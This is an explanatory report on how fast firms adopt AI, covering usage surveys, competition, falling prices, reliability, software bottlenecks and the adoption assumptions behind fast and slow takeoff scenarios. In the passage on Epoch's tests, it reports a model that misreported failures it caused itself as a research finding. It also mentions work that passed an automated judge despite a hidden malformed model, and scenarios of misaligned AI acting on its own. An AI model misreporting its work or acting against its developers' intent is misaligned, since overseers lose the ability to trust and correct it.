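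Usage records show faster growth than these surveys do. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that OpenAI sells to organisations. Its text output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that already had it in June 2025, output grew nearly fourfold, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers and would be missed by a survey that only counts adopters.

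However, the study covers a single product, and OpenAI employed or paid its authors. Four times as much text doesn't mean four times as much useful work, since longer answers count as growth. Still, the increase is too large to dismiss. Firms can expand their use of ChatGPT much faster than the railroads Mansfield studied could switch to diesels, because they have no old equipment to replace.

### Compared with computers and the internet

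People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up computers or the internet. AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five, according to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025). The first mass-market personal computer came out in 1981, and it took another 20 years for most American homes to have a computer.

By 2024, overall use of generative AI had grown faster than use of the computer or the internet, but its use at work had grown only about as fast as the computer's, according to research by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming that Appel and colleagues draw on. The research compared the technologies at the same length of time after each one's first mass-market product. AI's growth at work is less impressive than the computer's, because an employer had to buy a computer for each worker, while most workers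 could open a chatbot on a computer they already had.

In 2025, 40% of American employees said they used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. These figures cover workers, not firms, and many workers start using AI on their own. In Britain, 55% of employed people told the Office for National Statistics in mid-2026 that they used AI for work or study, while only 35% of firms with ten or more employees said they used it. An employee who uses a chatbot to finish a report sooner isn't responding to the firm's competitors, so some of AI's spread within firms doesn't depend on competition between them.

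### McKinsey's peer-pressure forecast

McKinsey made the strongest statistical claim for competitive pressure in a 2018 Harvard Business Review article, *How competition is driving AI's rapid adoption*. Based on surveys of about 1,600 executives and more than 3,000 companies, it said that pressure from peers influenced firms' decisions to adopt AI and use it throughout the business more than anything else. It described the effect as "an order of magnitude larger" than that of the profit firms expected from AI.

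The article doesn't say how McKinsey measured peer pressure or give the estimates, so the claim is hard to check. The claim also has the same problem as the early studies of cash machines, since a company and its rivals may all adopt AI early simply because it suits their industry's work. Executives who are enthusiastic about AI may also be more likely to adopt it and to believe their rivals are ahead.

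Even a sound estimate wouldn't show that profit matters little. A firm that matches its rivals usually does so because it expects to earn less otherwise. If the survey asked separately about expected profit and about competitors, some of the profit motive may have been counted as peer pressure.

McKinsey predicted that the share of companies using some form of AI would rise from 33% in 2018 to about 70% by 2030, and that the share that had fully absorbed it would rise from 3% to about 35%. Use passed 70% years early in McKinsey's own surveys, but the share of American firms using AI in the Census Bureau's data would have to triple to reach that level by 2030. McKinsey's surveys are the fairer comparison, because its 2018 figure was already far above the 3.7% that the Census Bureau found five years later.

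The forecast for full absorption looks much less likely to come true, though no current survey measures quite the same thing. Only 11% of S&P 500 companies, which have unusually large budgets, had deeply integrated AI in 2025. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's own survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but scaling up is an earlier stage than full absorption.

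The share of large organisations scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. If pressure from large adopters were forcing smaller firms to follow quickly, the smaller firms' share should have started to rise. But one year is a short test, and many small firms don't compete with large ones.

The early success of the 70% forecast isn't good evidence for McKinsey's explanation either. Its 2018 simulation covered technologies such as computer vision and virtual assistants. Four years later, ChatGPT made trying AI almost free, which would have increased adoption even among firms with no rivals.

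### What firms say about their reasons

British firms rarely mentioned competition when a survey asked why they were interested in AI. For *AI Adoption Research*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology put the question in early 2025 to 942 businesses that used AI, planned to use it or were considering it. Of these, 65% mentioned efficiency or productivity, while only 12% mentioned gaining an advantage over competitors or keeping up with them. Another 12% mentioned keeping up with trends in their industry or in technology.

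The same research included 100 longer interviews, in which many adopters said they had adopted AI mainly to stay competitive. One large company called AI "imperative to survival". Adopters tended to believe that most businesses were already using AI and that they would fall behind without it, but the survey found that only 16% of businesses used it.

Competitive pressure can therefore work through mistaken beliefs about rivals. Managers who think that everyone else has AI may adopt it before they lose any customers to a competitor. This could spread AI quickly at first, particularly where a trial costs little. But that belief is a weak reason to reorganise a company, and managers may lose interest if they find out that their rivals are no further ahead.

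The two sets of answers don't necessarily conflict. A manager who wants AI for efficiency may want efficiency because a rival has cut prices. "Staying competitive" can also be a general phrase for running the business well, which people are more likely to use in an hour's conversation than in a 20-minute survey. The interviews covered only firms that had agreed to a follow-up, so they can't show how common the motive is.

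Neither method can show what a firm would have done without its rivals. Suppose an accountancy firm buys an AI tool in March and its owner says competitors forced the decision. If the tool saves more than it costs, the firm might have bought it in April anyway. Another owner might mention only the hours saved, without realising that the firm looked into the tool because a rival had started offering faster service.

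In the 2025 survey, 81% of firms with no plans to adopt AI said one reason was that they didn't see a use for it. The share of all businesses that considered AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. This may be because AI had improved, competitors had shown what it could do, or there was so much news about it.

Some of the pressure comes from customers. DSIT found that non-users often took up new technology because clients asked for it. One construction company said its clients were driving the change because they had larger budgets. This is closer to what happened in online banking than to pressure from a rival that has quietly cut its costs.

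### Do firms follow their rivals or their partners?

In a 2024 study, Johannes Dahlke and colleagues trained a language model to recognise AI use from the website text of firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, then mapped the hyperlinks between more than 380,000 of these firms. Firms were more likely to use AI if they had links to organisations with deep AI knowledge, or were in regions and industries where such knowledge was concentrated. Adopters formed a rather closed cluster, which the researchers thought would slow AI's spread to other firms.

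The result fits the epidemic model better than the competitive one. A company's website usually links to its suppliers, customers and partners, and the company has little reason to send visitors to a rival. If AI spreads along these links, firms are probably learning from organisations they work with. However, firms that already use AI may choose partners that use it too, which would produce the same pattern. What a company says about AI on its website may also differ from what it does.

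How useful AI is for an industry's work seems to explain differences in adoption between industries better than how hard its firms compete. ONS found that 58% of British information and communication firms used AI, compared with 13% in construction, where many small builders compete for work. In the S&P 500, nearly half of the utilities showed no sign of using AI, which could reflect their protection from competition. But the share was even higher, at 55%, among energy companies, many of which sell oil and gas in world markets.

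None of these studies compares firms whose local rivals had adopted AI to different degrees at the same time, as Hernández-Murillo and colleagues did for online banking. Such a study should be possible for accountants, estate agents or dentists, who compete locally but can buy the same AI tools at the same price. It would have to account for local conditions, since firms in a town with skilled workers might all use more AI.

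### What early adopters have gained

In the 2025 British survey, 77% of businesses that had adopted AI reported no change in revenue and 12% reported an increase. Only 16% of businesses used AI, so about 2% of all businesses had adopted it and increased their revenue since, though not necessarily because of AI. Few firms could have been losing many customers to a rival that had grown after adopting AI.

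Productivity gains and cost savings are more common but usually modest. Ingham reports that half of adopters in the 2026 survey said their overall productivity had risen modestly. Costs fell for 24% and rose for 9%, while 64% saw no immediate effect. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations. If the 24% applies to all current users, about one British business in thirteen had cut its costs with AI, which is enough to put some competitors under pressure in the future.

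Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect from AI on productivity so far. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and those in America expected 2.25%. Gains of that size matter to a whole economy, but the claim about competition requires a much larger advantage. Minimills had a productivity lead of about 7.5%, and they still took decades to win half of the steel market.

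A few firms could gain far more than the average, and those firms would be the most likely to displace others. Executives' forecasts may also be too low if AI improves faster than they expect. But the forecasts still affect adoption now, because managers who expect to gain 1.4% over three years have little reason to rush.

Yu and colleagues found that technology companies with no sign of AI use had an average net profit margin of 14.4% between 2016 and 2025. Companies that had AI only in particular products or processes averaged 12.4%, and those that had integrated it deeply averaged 17.4%. This pattern resembles the productivity J-curve, but the study compared different companies instead of following the same ones as they adopted AI. Revenue per employee was not clearly higher among heavy users of AI.

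Profitable companies may simply be better able to afford AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that listed American companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than those without it, and spent more heavily on research. Many of these advantages probably predate ChatGPT, so any difference in profits between adopters and other firms may partly reflect strengths the adopters already had.

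None of these surveys measures market share, which would be the most direct evidence of competitive pressure. A firm's revenue can stay flat while it gains share in a shrinking market, or while it cuts prices and sells more. Adopters may therefore have begun to take customers from other firms, as may AI-based entrants, but nobody has yet shown this on a large scale for either group.

McKinsey's 2018 article predicted that leading adopters would lose cash at first, gain only after five to seven years, and more than double their operating cash flow by 2030, while laggards would lose about 20% of theirs. If that timetable starts with the arrival of generative AI in late 2022, the large gains shouldn't appear before about 2028. Weak results in 2026 are consistent with the forecast, but they mean that most laggards have little to fear yet from adopters' profits.

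### Competition among AI suppliers

Competition among the companies that sell AI can also spread the technology, even if the firms that buy it put no pressure on one another. In the earlier example with five firms, a cheaper process was worth about 206 a year to the first adopter, 139 to the fourth and 116 to the fifth. Suppose serving each firm costs a supplier 50 a year. A single supplier that must charge every firm the same price earns the most by charging about 139 and selling to four firms. It could win the fifth by charging 116, but it would lose more on the other four than it gained.

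If several suppliers offer the same process, they undercut each other until the price is close to 50, and all five firms adopt. The fifth firm adopts because the price has fallen, while the rivalry among the five firms has not changed.

The example also shows why widespread adoption may not raise profits. With all five firms using the process at a price of 50, each keeps about 82 a year, down from 100 before any of them adopted it. Their customers get most of the benefit through lower prices. So weak profits among adopters don't by themselves show that a technology is useless. But these firms would still notice that their costs had fallen, and most British adopters in 2026 had not noticed such a fall.

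AI suppliers do compete for the same customers. The St. Louis Fed reports that OpenAI's share of Ramp's customers rose quickly in early 2023 but levelled off late in 2025. Anthropic's share began growing in 2024 and grew faster in early 2026, and by October more of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic than any other supplier Ramp tracks. A market leader that can lose its position this quickly has good reason to improve its products or lower its prices.

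But lower prices may not speed up adoption much. Appel and colleagues found that businesses using Anthropic's models through their own software tended to use them most for relatively expensive tasks, and that price had only a weak effect on use. This evidence comes from a company that sells AI, and it covers only firms that had already decided to buy, so it leaves out any that stayed away because of the price. Expensive tasks may also be popular because they are the most valuable.

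The British evidence points the same way, though. Only 23% of businesses in the 2025 survey said high cost had kept them from adopting AI, compared with 60% that cited a lack of skills or knowledge. Among those already using AI, 27% had spent nothing on it in 2024. A price cut can't do much for a firm that already uses a free tool or doesn't know what to do with AI.

Suppliers may do more to spread AI when they compete on quality and convenience. In the same survey, 59% of businesses that used or planned to use AI intended to build it into their existing systems. Software companies can make this easier by adding AI to products that firms already have. An office might then start using AI after a routine update, without its managers deciding to adopt it or checking what competitors were doing.

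## Could more capable AI remove the causes of delay?

More capable AI could remove some of the causes of delay, but probably not all. It is getting cheaper unusually fast, runs on computers that firms already own, and may soon do much of the work of integrating itself into a business. It is less able to shorten a regulator's waiting period or the time it takes to build a power station, and it may make workers more determined to resist it.

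*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, sets out both sides of this dispute. One side expects very capable systems to adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own adoption. The other expects that getting approval, settling liability, reorganising and building will take years however capable the systems become. People can agree about how fast AI itself will improve and still take different sides.

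Sarma and colleagues find the evidence mixed. In one experiment they cite, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. But those programmers used AI from early 2025, and most of the RAND study's other evidence on productivity is at least as old, so results from 2026 give a better test.

### A price that falls 13-fold a year

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, that price has fallen about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), this decline is four times as fast as that of DNA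 sequencing prices and 18 times as fast as that of lithium battery prices.

The price of a given level of AI performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but 4.7-fold a year after two years. The rate also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for another.

Even the slowest of these rates could greatly speed up adoption if the price of AI were what held firms back. In the earlier model where firms buy a machine once it is cheap enough, adoption rose from 10% to 90% in nearly 15 years when the price fell about 14% a year. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the same rise would take about ten months. But if AI is only a tenth of a project's cost, as may have been true of computers, and the rest doesn't get cheaper, even free AI would raise adoption from 10% to only about 12%.

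Firms' AI bills can also rise while prices fall, because people use more AI and choose better models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that put no limit on its programmers' use of AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per active programmer. That is still small next to a programmer's salary, so for work of this kind the price of AI is already a minor obstacle, and further price cuts can't remove much delay.

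### Hiring an AI instead of installing one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, popularised the idea of a "drop-in remote worker" in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Firms get little from a chatbot until they redesign some of their work around it. A drop-in worker would use a firm's email and software, read its documents and take on assignments like a new colleague, so the firm could skip most of the redesign.

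The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in late 2025 that slow adoption was a sign that AI models still lacked important abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job as people do. He reasoned that companies hire people all the time, even though a new employee needs months to become useful and may turn out to be bad at the job. An AI that could do the job would be easier to take on, in his view, because it could read the company's files in minutes and every copy would be as good as the one the company had tested.

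If Patel was right, much of the delay should end when those abilities arrive, because a firm would need fewer people with AI skills and less reorganisation before it saw any benefit. However, the argument works best for jobs that already exist. A firm that replaced an employee with an AI and changed nothing else would miss the larger gains, as the textile mill that kept its old shafts did.

AI can already do some of its own integration work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that updates customer records, installs and tests software, and troubleshoots problems on the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier OpenAI model scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A small business with no technical staff could benefit a lot. But it would need to trust the model with its records, and with a score of 72.6%,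 somebody would still have to notice and fix many failures.

The research group Epoch AI tested leading models as employees by giving them its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. One model set a limit too low in an experiment, which left 22% of the runs without an answer, and then reported the failures as a finding about the AI systems it was testing. Another saw many examples of Epoch's charts and still produced a cluttered one, which suggests that it couldn't pick up a house style as a new designer would. In November 2026, Hong tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard for an employee (*How good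 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

One exception supports Patel. Epoch had dropped a simple charting task from the test because a model could usually do it acceptably in one try, and its staff soon began to automate that step in their daily work. In this case, adoption followed quickly once the AI was good enough, but a small organisation that studies AI for a living is likely to adopt it much faster than a bank.

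### Mistakes and the cost of finding them

An unreliable system delays adoption because people have to check its work. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) noted that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. Reliability has improved very quickly since then, at least on some kinds of work.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, such as floor plans, 3D models and animated advertisements, at least as well as the professional who was paid to do them. The best AI agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported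 41.3% for the newest version.

A rise like this can have no effect on adoption for a while and then suddenly matter. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project. A client could first pay $50 for an AI attempt, spend $100 worth of time checking it, and hire the freelancer only if the attempt fails. On average, this would cost the client $150 plus $600 times the chance of failure.

| Share of AI attempts that succeed | Average cost of trying AI first | Compared with hiring the freelancer at once |
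|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $735 | $135 more |
| 15.8% | $655 | $55 more |
| 41.3% | $502 | $98 less |

With these costs, AI becomes worth trying once it succeeds a quarter of the time. The example leaves out the days lost on failed attempts, which would put off a client in a hurry. It also treats all projects alike, but a client who knows which ones AI does well could start using it for those much earlier.

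Checking costs more than computing in this example, so a firm would gain a lot if AI could check the work too. In mid-2026 it couldn't do so reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that worked well on older models, but it passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive image of a bathroom with a 3D model that was malformed, which a judge could see only by opening the model. Better models should also be better judges, but for now a firm that lets AI approve its own work risks missing mistakes that customers will find.

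Freelance projects are among the easiest work for a firm to hand over to AI, because the client writes a brief and accepts or rejects the result without having to reorganise a department. If competition can spread AI within a few years anywhere, this should be visible early in freelance work.

### The stage that holds up the rest

AI can be excellent at most of a process and still speed it up less than one might expect. If a process takes 100 days and AI makes 80 of them instantaneous, the other 20 days remain and the whole goes only five times faster. In general, if AI makes a share $p$ of the time disappear, the process speeds up by a factor of

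$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

At 90% the factor is 10, and at 95% it is 20. The last few tasks therefore add the most, and a model that can do a little more than its predecessor may bring a much larger gain. This supports the expectation of a sudden change, as long as AI can eventually do those tasks.

A fivefold gain isn't automatic either. Suppose a company has 80 people who write code and 20 who check it, and AI takes over all the writing. If the same 20 check at the same speed, the company's output doesn't rise. To produce five times as much, it has to turn the other 80 into equally good checkers. It could also dismiss them and produce the same amount with a fifth of the staff, which would be a far larger cost advantage than minimills had. A bottleneck therefore limits output more than it limits competitive pressure.

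Software provides the best data on this so far. Programmers adopted AI agents quickly: *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that between 16% and 23% of 129,134 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, used them within months of their arrival. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, then measured what AI did to the output of more than 100,000 programmers there. They matched each programmer who adopted a tool with a similar one from a year earlier. Those who used every generation of tools produced:

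| Stage | Increase after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 1,600% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 30% |

The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it. Demirer and colleagues fitted a simple model to the pattern, in which each stage combines the work it receives with human effort. With their estimates, it can be written as

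$$Y = \left(0.75\,X^{-3} + 0.25\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here $X$ is the work arriving from the previous stage, $H$ is human effort at this stage, and $Y$ is the stage's output. All three equal 1 before AI. If $X$ becomes infinite while $H$ stays at 1, $Y$ rises to only 1.59. After five such stages, an infinite supply of code would raise releases by about 9%, roughly what simple autocomplete tools had already achieved.

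If the model is right, better code-writing alone can therefore add almost no further releases. Newer agents got well past 9% because they also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. Demirer and colleagues think the gap may narrow as AI takes on more of those stages. They call their model highly stylised, and it does not predict how soon that will happen.

Customers may be the next bottleneck. The number of new iPhone apps rose from at most about 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, yet people didn't use each month's new apps any more in total than before. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. Either way, a rival that ships twice as many apps hasn't necessarily taken anyone's customers. (The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the effects could be larger.)

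### One company's order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for review. Active programmers averaged 21.2 each per month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

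That is very quick compared with the railroads, which took nine years on average to go from 10% to 90% diesel. But AI doesn't explain all of it. He et al. compared programmers who used AI with colleagues who didn't in the same months, and estimate that AI raised output by 46%. Even that figure is uncertain, because programmers chose how much to use AI. He et al. also consider the company an unusually favourable case.

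The order to use AI set off a wave of adoption but had little immediate effect on output. Each programmer's output rose only once they began using AI, by about 12% at first and more with further use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. This could mean that people still need practice to use AI well, or that the most productive programmers used it more. Managers who fear a competitor can give such an order in a day, but their programmers need longer to gain experience.

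Better models didn't clearly speed up this learning. AI users at the company gained no more than non-users after any of three major model releases, though by then so few people worked without AI that the comparison is weak. Demirer and colleagues, using a far larger sample, did find gains after major releases.

Old software was a bigger obstacle. AI raised output by 44% in codebases started since 2022. In older ones, the increase was only 12% and wasn't statistically significant. The newer code also used more modern technology, so age may not be the whole reason. Old factories had similar trouble with new machines, but AI may itself be able to rebuild old software. Anthropic reports that its newest models helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", which move a program from one system to another. If ordinary companies can do the same, one of start-ups' main advantages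 over established firms will shrink.

The company also used AI to relieve the review bottleneck that AI had created. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Automated reviews then spread from 19% of pull requests to 84%, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company didn't have to undo changes more often than before, which is encouraging, but some software faults take years to appear.

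### Approval, liability and resistance

AI can help with the paperwork for an approval, but much of the delay comes from waiting for results. If it takes two years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks, a better application doesn't shorten the trial. A more capable system might choose drugs that are more likely to pass, which would reduce the number of failed trials but not the length of successful ones. Governments can shorten some waits by changing the rules, but that is a political decision.

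More reliable AI would partly solve the problem of liability. When an AI gives a client bad tax advice, somebody has to pay, and that risk is cheaper to insure if the AI makes fewer mistakes. But insurers need a record of past mistakes to set a price. If suppliers replace their models every few months, each new model may have almost no record, even if it is better than the last. Rapid progress could therefore slow adoption in fields where one mistake is very expensive.

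Workers may resist AI more as it improves. The soccer-ball cutters in Sialkot had reason to discourage a tool that slowed them down only temporarily, and a bonus of a month's pay was enough to change that. A drop-in AI worker threatens the whole job of the person who has to teach it how the office works, so paying that person to cooperate could cost far more than a month's wages. Sarma and colleagues add that labour opposition and public backlash could lead to political limits on AI. These obstacles are likely to last longest in hospitals, schools and government, where weak competition already gives managers less reason to hurry.

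### Things that have to be built

Most offices already have the computers and internet connections they need to use AI. Some firms don't need a supplier's data centre, because the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading ones, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

Suppliers have to build data centres, and chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. That is very fast for physical equipment, but the company with the doubling target increased its spending per programmer 20-fold in nine months. If most firms tried to do that at once, they would probably face shortages or higher prices.

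AI helps least with physical work. Even if AI can design a factory in an afternoon, the concrete still has to set, and a robot has to be made and delivered before it can replace anyone. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. It also points out that cheap digital work gives people a strong incentive to remove the physical bottlenecks. If a new drug or battery takes a week to design and three years to test, investors will fund faster testing.

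### What would show that the delays are shrinking

More users, higher test scores and more AI-written code would be weak evidence that these delays are shrinking, because all three can rise while the rest of a business stays the same.

| Cause of delay | What more capable AI could change | Evidence that the delay is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The price of AI, and some of the cost of setting it up | The full cost of AI projects falls, including staff time |
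| Skills | How much users need to know | Light users gain nearly as much as heavy users |
| Reorganisation | Routine integration and the conversion of old software | Old firms and old software gain as much as new ones |
| Reliability | The number of mistakes and the work of finding them | Firms check less of AI's work and serious errors don't rise |
| Regulation and liability | The quality of applications and the risk of harm | Approvals take less time and insurers cover AI's mistakes cheaply |
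| Physical equipment | Design and planning | Builders finish comparable projects sooner |

Across the whole process, releases of software should start to rise nearly as fast as coding, and people should use what programmers release.

An especially useful measurement would be how long firms take to hand a task over to AI once it is good enough. If Patel is right, this delay should be short in most industries, but if the main obstacles are legal or organisational, firms will still take years to hand over work that AI has clearly mastered. Freelance design and animation could be an early test, because the Remote Labor Index already measures how often AI meets the professional standard.

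Sarma and colleagues doubt that evidence of this kind will settle the dispute gradually. People who expect fast diffusion can reply that today's delays are weak evidence about systems able to overcome them. That reply is reasonable while AI still fails most freelance projects and every task in Epoch's test. It would be much less convincing if AI passed nearly all of them and clients still hired people for the same work.

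## What do fast and slow takeoff scenarios assume about adoption?

AI could become far more capable within a few years even if most firms were slow to use it, because AI companies can use it to improve AI. A sudden economic boom would need much faster adoption, including in industries that have usually taken decades to change. People often confuse these two scenarios, partly because "fast" and "slow" takeoff have several meanings.

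### What "fast" and "slow" mean

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff from the arrival of human-level AI to that of AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Because this definition considers only capability, a takeoff could count as fast even if nobody outside one laboratory had used the AI.

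In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, roughly six times the recent rate. Even a "slow" takeoff would therefore be the fastest growth the world economy has ever had, far faster than growth during the spread of electricity.

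Christiano's measure depends on adoption, since AI that nobody uses adds nothing to output. If firms use early systems widely, output may double over four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff is slow. If they barely use AI until it far exceeds human ability, and output then doubles within a year, the takeoff is fast. Slow adoption of early AI therefore makes a fast takeoff more likely by this definition, but only if firms adopt later AI quickly enough for output to double within a year.

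### Three years to develop, ten to deploy

Davidson separated the two kinds of takeoff in his 2023 report and its summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. For capabilities, he measured the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily do all of them. If AI reached human level by 2100, he put the chance of this transition taking less than three years at about 50%, and less than one year at 25%. He warned that further evidence could easily change these numbers.

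Davidson counts AI as "readily" able to do a task if a firm could profitably hand the task over with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. A task that would take five years of reorganisation doesn't count until AI improves enough to bring that below one year. This measure of capability therefore includes some of the complementary investment that has delayed the adoption of past technologies.

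Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) as AI able to do a fifth of them. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year by then, and possibly a hundredfold. Fivefold growth would close the gap in just under six years and hundredfold growth in two. But he saw reasons the last tasks might be much harder to automate. People have automated perhaps 80% of the cognitive work of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that come nowhere near automating all of it.

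Davidson expected deployment to take longer. If AI did what its developers intended, he thought firms would need about ten years to go from using it in 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%. New technologies usually take decades to affect growth, workers and organisations would resist being replaced, and people would be cautious about handing decisions to machines. Ten years is moderate by the bands used here, but still much faster than the spread of electric motors through American factories. Davidson held this view only weakly, and the figure is a judgement rather than an estimate from data.

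He also gave two reasons why AI's impact might arrive suddenly. AI companies might keep their best systems for research until further progress slowed, then try to sell them everywhere at once. And superhuman AI might quickly overcome barriers to its own use, for instance by honestly persuading regulators that it could cure diseases. If AI did not do what its developers intended, he expected its impact to grow faster than its capabilities, because it could act without waiting for anyone to adopt it.

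These forecasts date from early 2023, when Davidson thought AI couldn't readily automate even 1% of tasks and was unlikely to reach human level by 2030. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites his more recent finding that automating AI research would produce explosive growth only under demanding conditions.

### The adoption that a capability takeoff needs

A fast capability takeoff needs adoption by the people who develop AI and the chips it runs on. In 2023, Davidson estimated annual spending at about $20 billion on AI software research and about $100 billion on hardware research, together roughly 0.1% of world output. In principle, AI could have kept improving itself even if the other 99.9% of the economy had not adopted it.

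Most of the usual causes of delay are weaker in AI research. Researchers already know the technology, much of their work is code, and few regulations stop them from using AI. Davidson therefore expected AI's impact on AI research to follow its capabilities fairly closely. By the time AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, he thought it would have automated 20% to 40% of the tasks in AI research, speeding up that research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. This effect would grow as AI did more of the work, shortening the takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

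The claim about competitive pressure is also more plausible for AI laboratories than for most firms. A laboratory that improves its models faster can win customers from its rivals, as the rapid changes in AI suppliers' market shares suggest. When a rival releases a model, other laboratories can see roughly what it has achieved, even if they can't see how.

The most extreme fast takeoff scenario needs almost no adoption outside the laboratories. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI, as expecting economic growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Under this forecast, firms' use of AI need not change much beforehand, so statistics on that use can't count against it.

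Slow adoption outside AI laboratories could still slow a capability takeoff by reducing its funding. Investors are paying for chips and data centres because they expect other businesses to buy AI. If those businesses buy much less than expected, laboratories may have to train smaller models. Chip factories also take years to build and depend on a long supply chain. A laboratory can use AI in its own work without waiting for other businesses to adopt it, but it probably can't keep expanding for a decade without customers.

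Fast progress may also give those customers a reason to wait. Reorganising a business so that AI can do a fifth of its work is expensive, and much of that money may be wasted if an AI that can do nearly all the work arrives two years later. Many firms might sensibly skip the intermediate stage, so adoption would look slow until shortly before it became very fast.

### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues made similar assumptions in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each new model to help develop the next. AI makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster in early 2026 and about 50 times as fast by late 2027, when superhuman AI researchers work inside the company.

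OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for much of this time. In July 2027 it releases a cheaper one to the public, and other firms then almost stop hiring new programmers. Most of the economy has little effect on the story before that release. The pressure to move quickly comes mainly from China, whose leading laboratory is a few months behind, and American officials fear losing the race.

The scenario makes much stronger assumptions about adoption once superintelligence arrives. In 2028 governments set up special economic zones with few regulations, and AI designs robots and directs the conversion of car factories to make them. Kokotajlo and colleagues project output of a million robots a month within about half a year. They compare this with the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making aircraft and tanks.

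The factories in that comparison changed quickly because the government decided what they should make and bought all of it, not because they were competing for customers. Rapid adoption in *AI 2027* likewise depends on governments being willing to suspend their usual rules, as well as on AI that can manage the work. Evidence about how banks follow one another is little help in predicting whether a government would suspend its rules.

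### Economic models without competing firms

Formal models of AI and growth also tend to leave out the process by which one firm follows another. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) lets users simulate the effects of AI on the world economy. In the model, larger AI models can do more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing power. In simplified form, the share of tasks that AI can do is

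$$f = f_0 + (1 - f_0)\,\frac{\log C - \log C_0}{\log T - \log C_0}$$

Here $C$ is the effective compute used to train the largest model. Automation begins to spread when $C$ reaches $C_0$, where AI can do a share $f_0$ of tasks, and is complete when $C$ reaches $T$. Suppose $f_0$ is close to zero and $T$ is 10,000 times $C_0$. Each tenfold increase in compute then lets AI do another quarter of all tasks. If compute grows tenfold a year, AI can do all tasks four years after $C$ reaches $C_0$.

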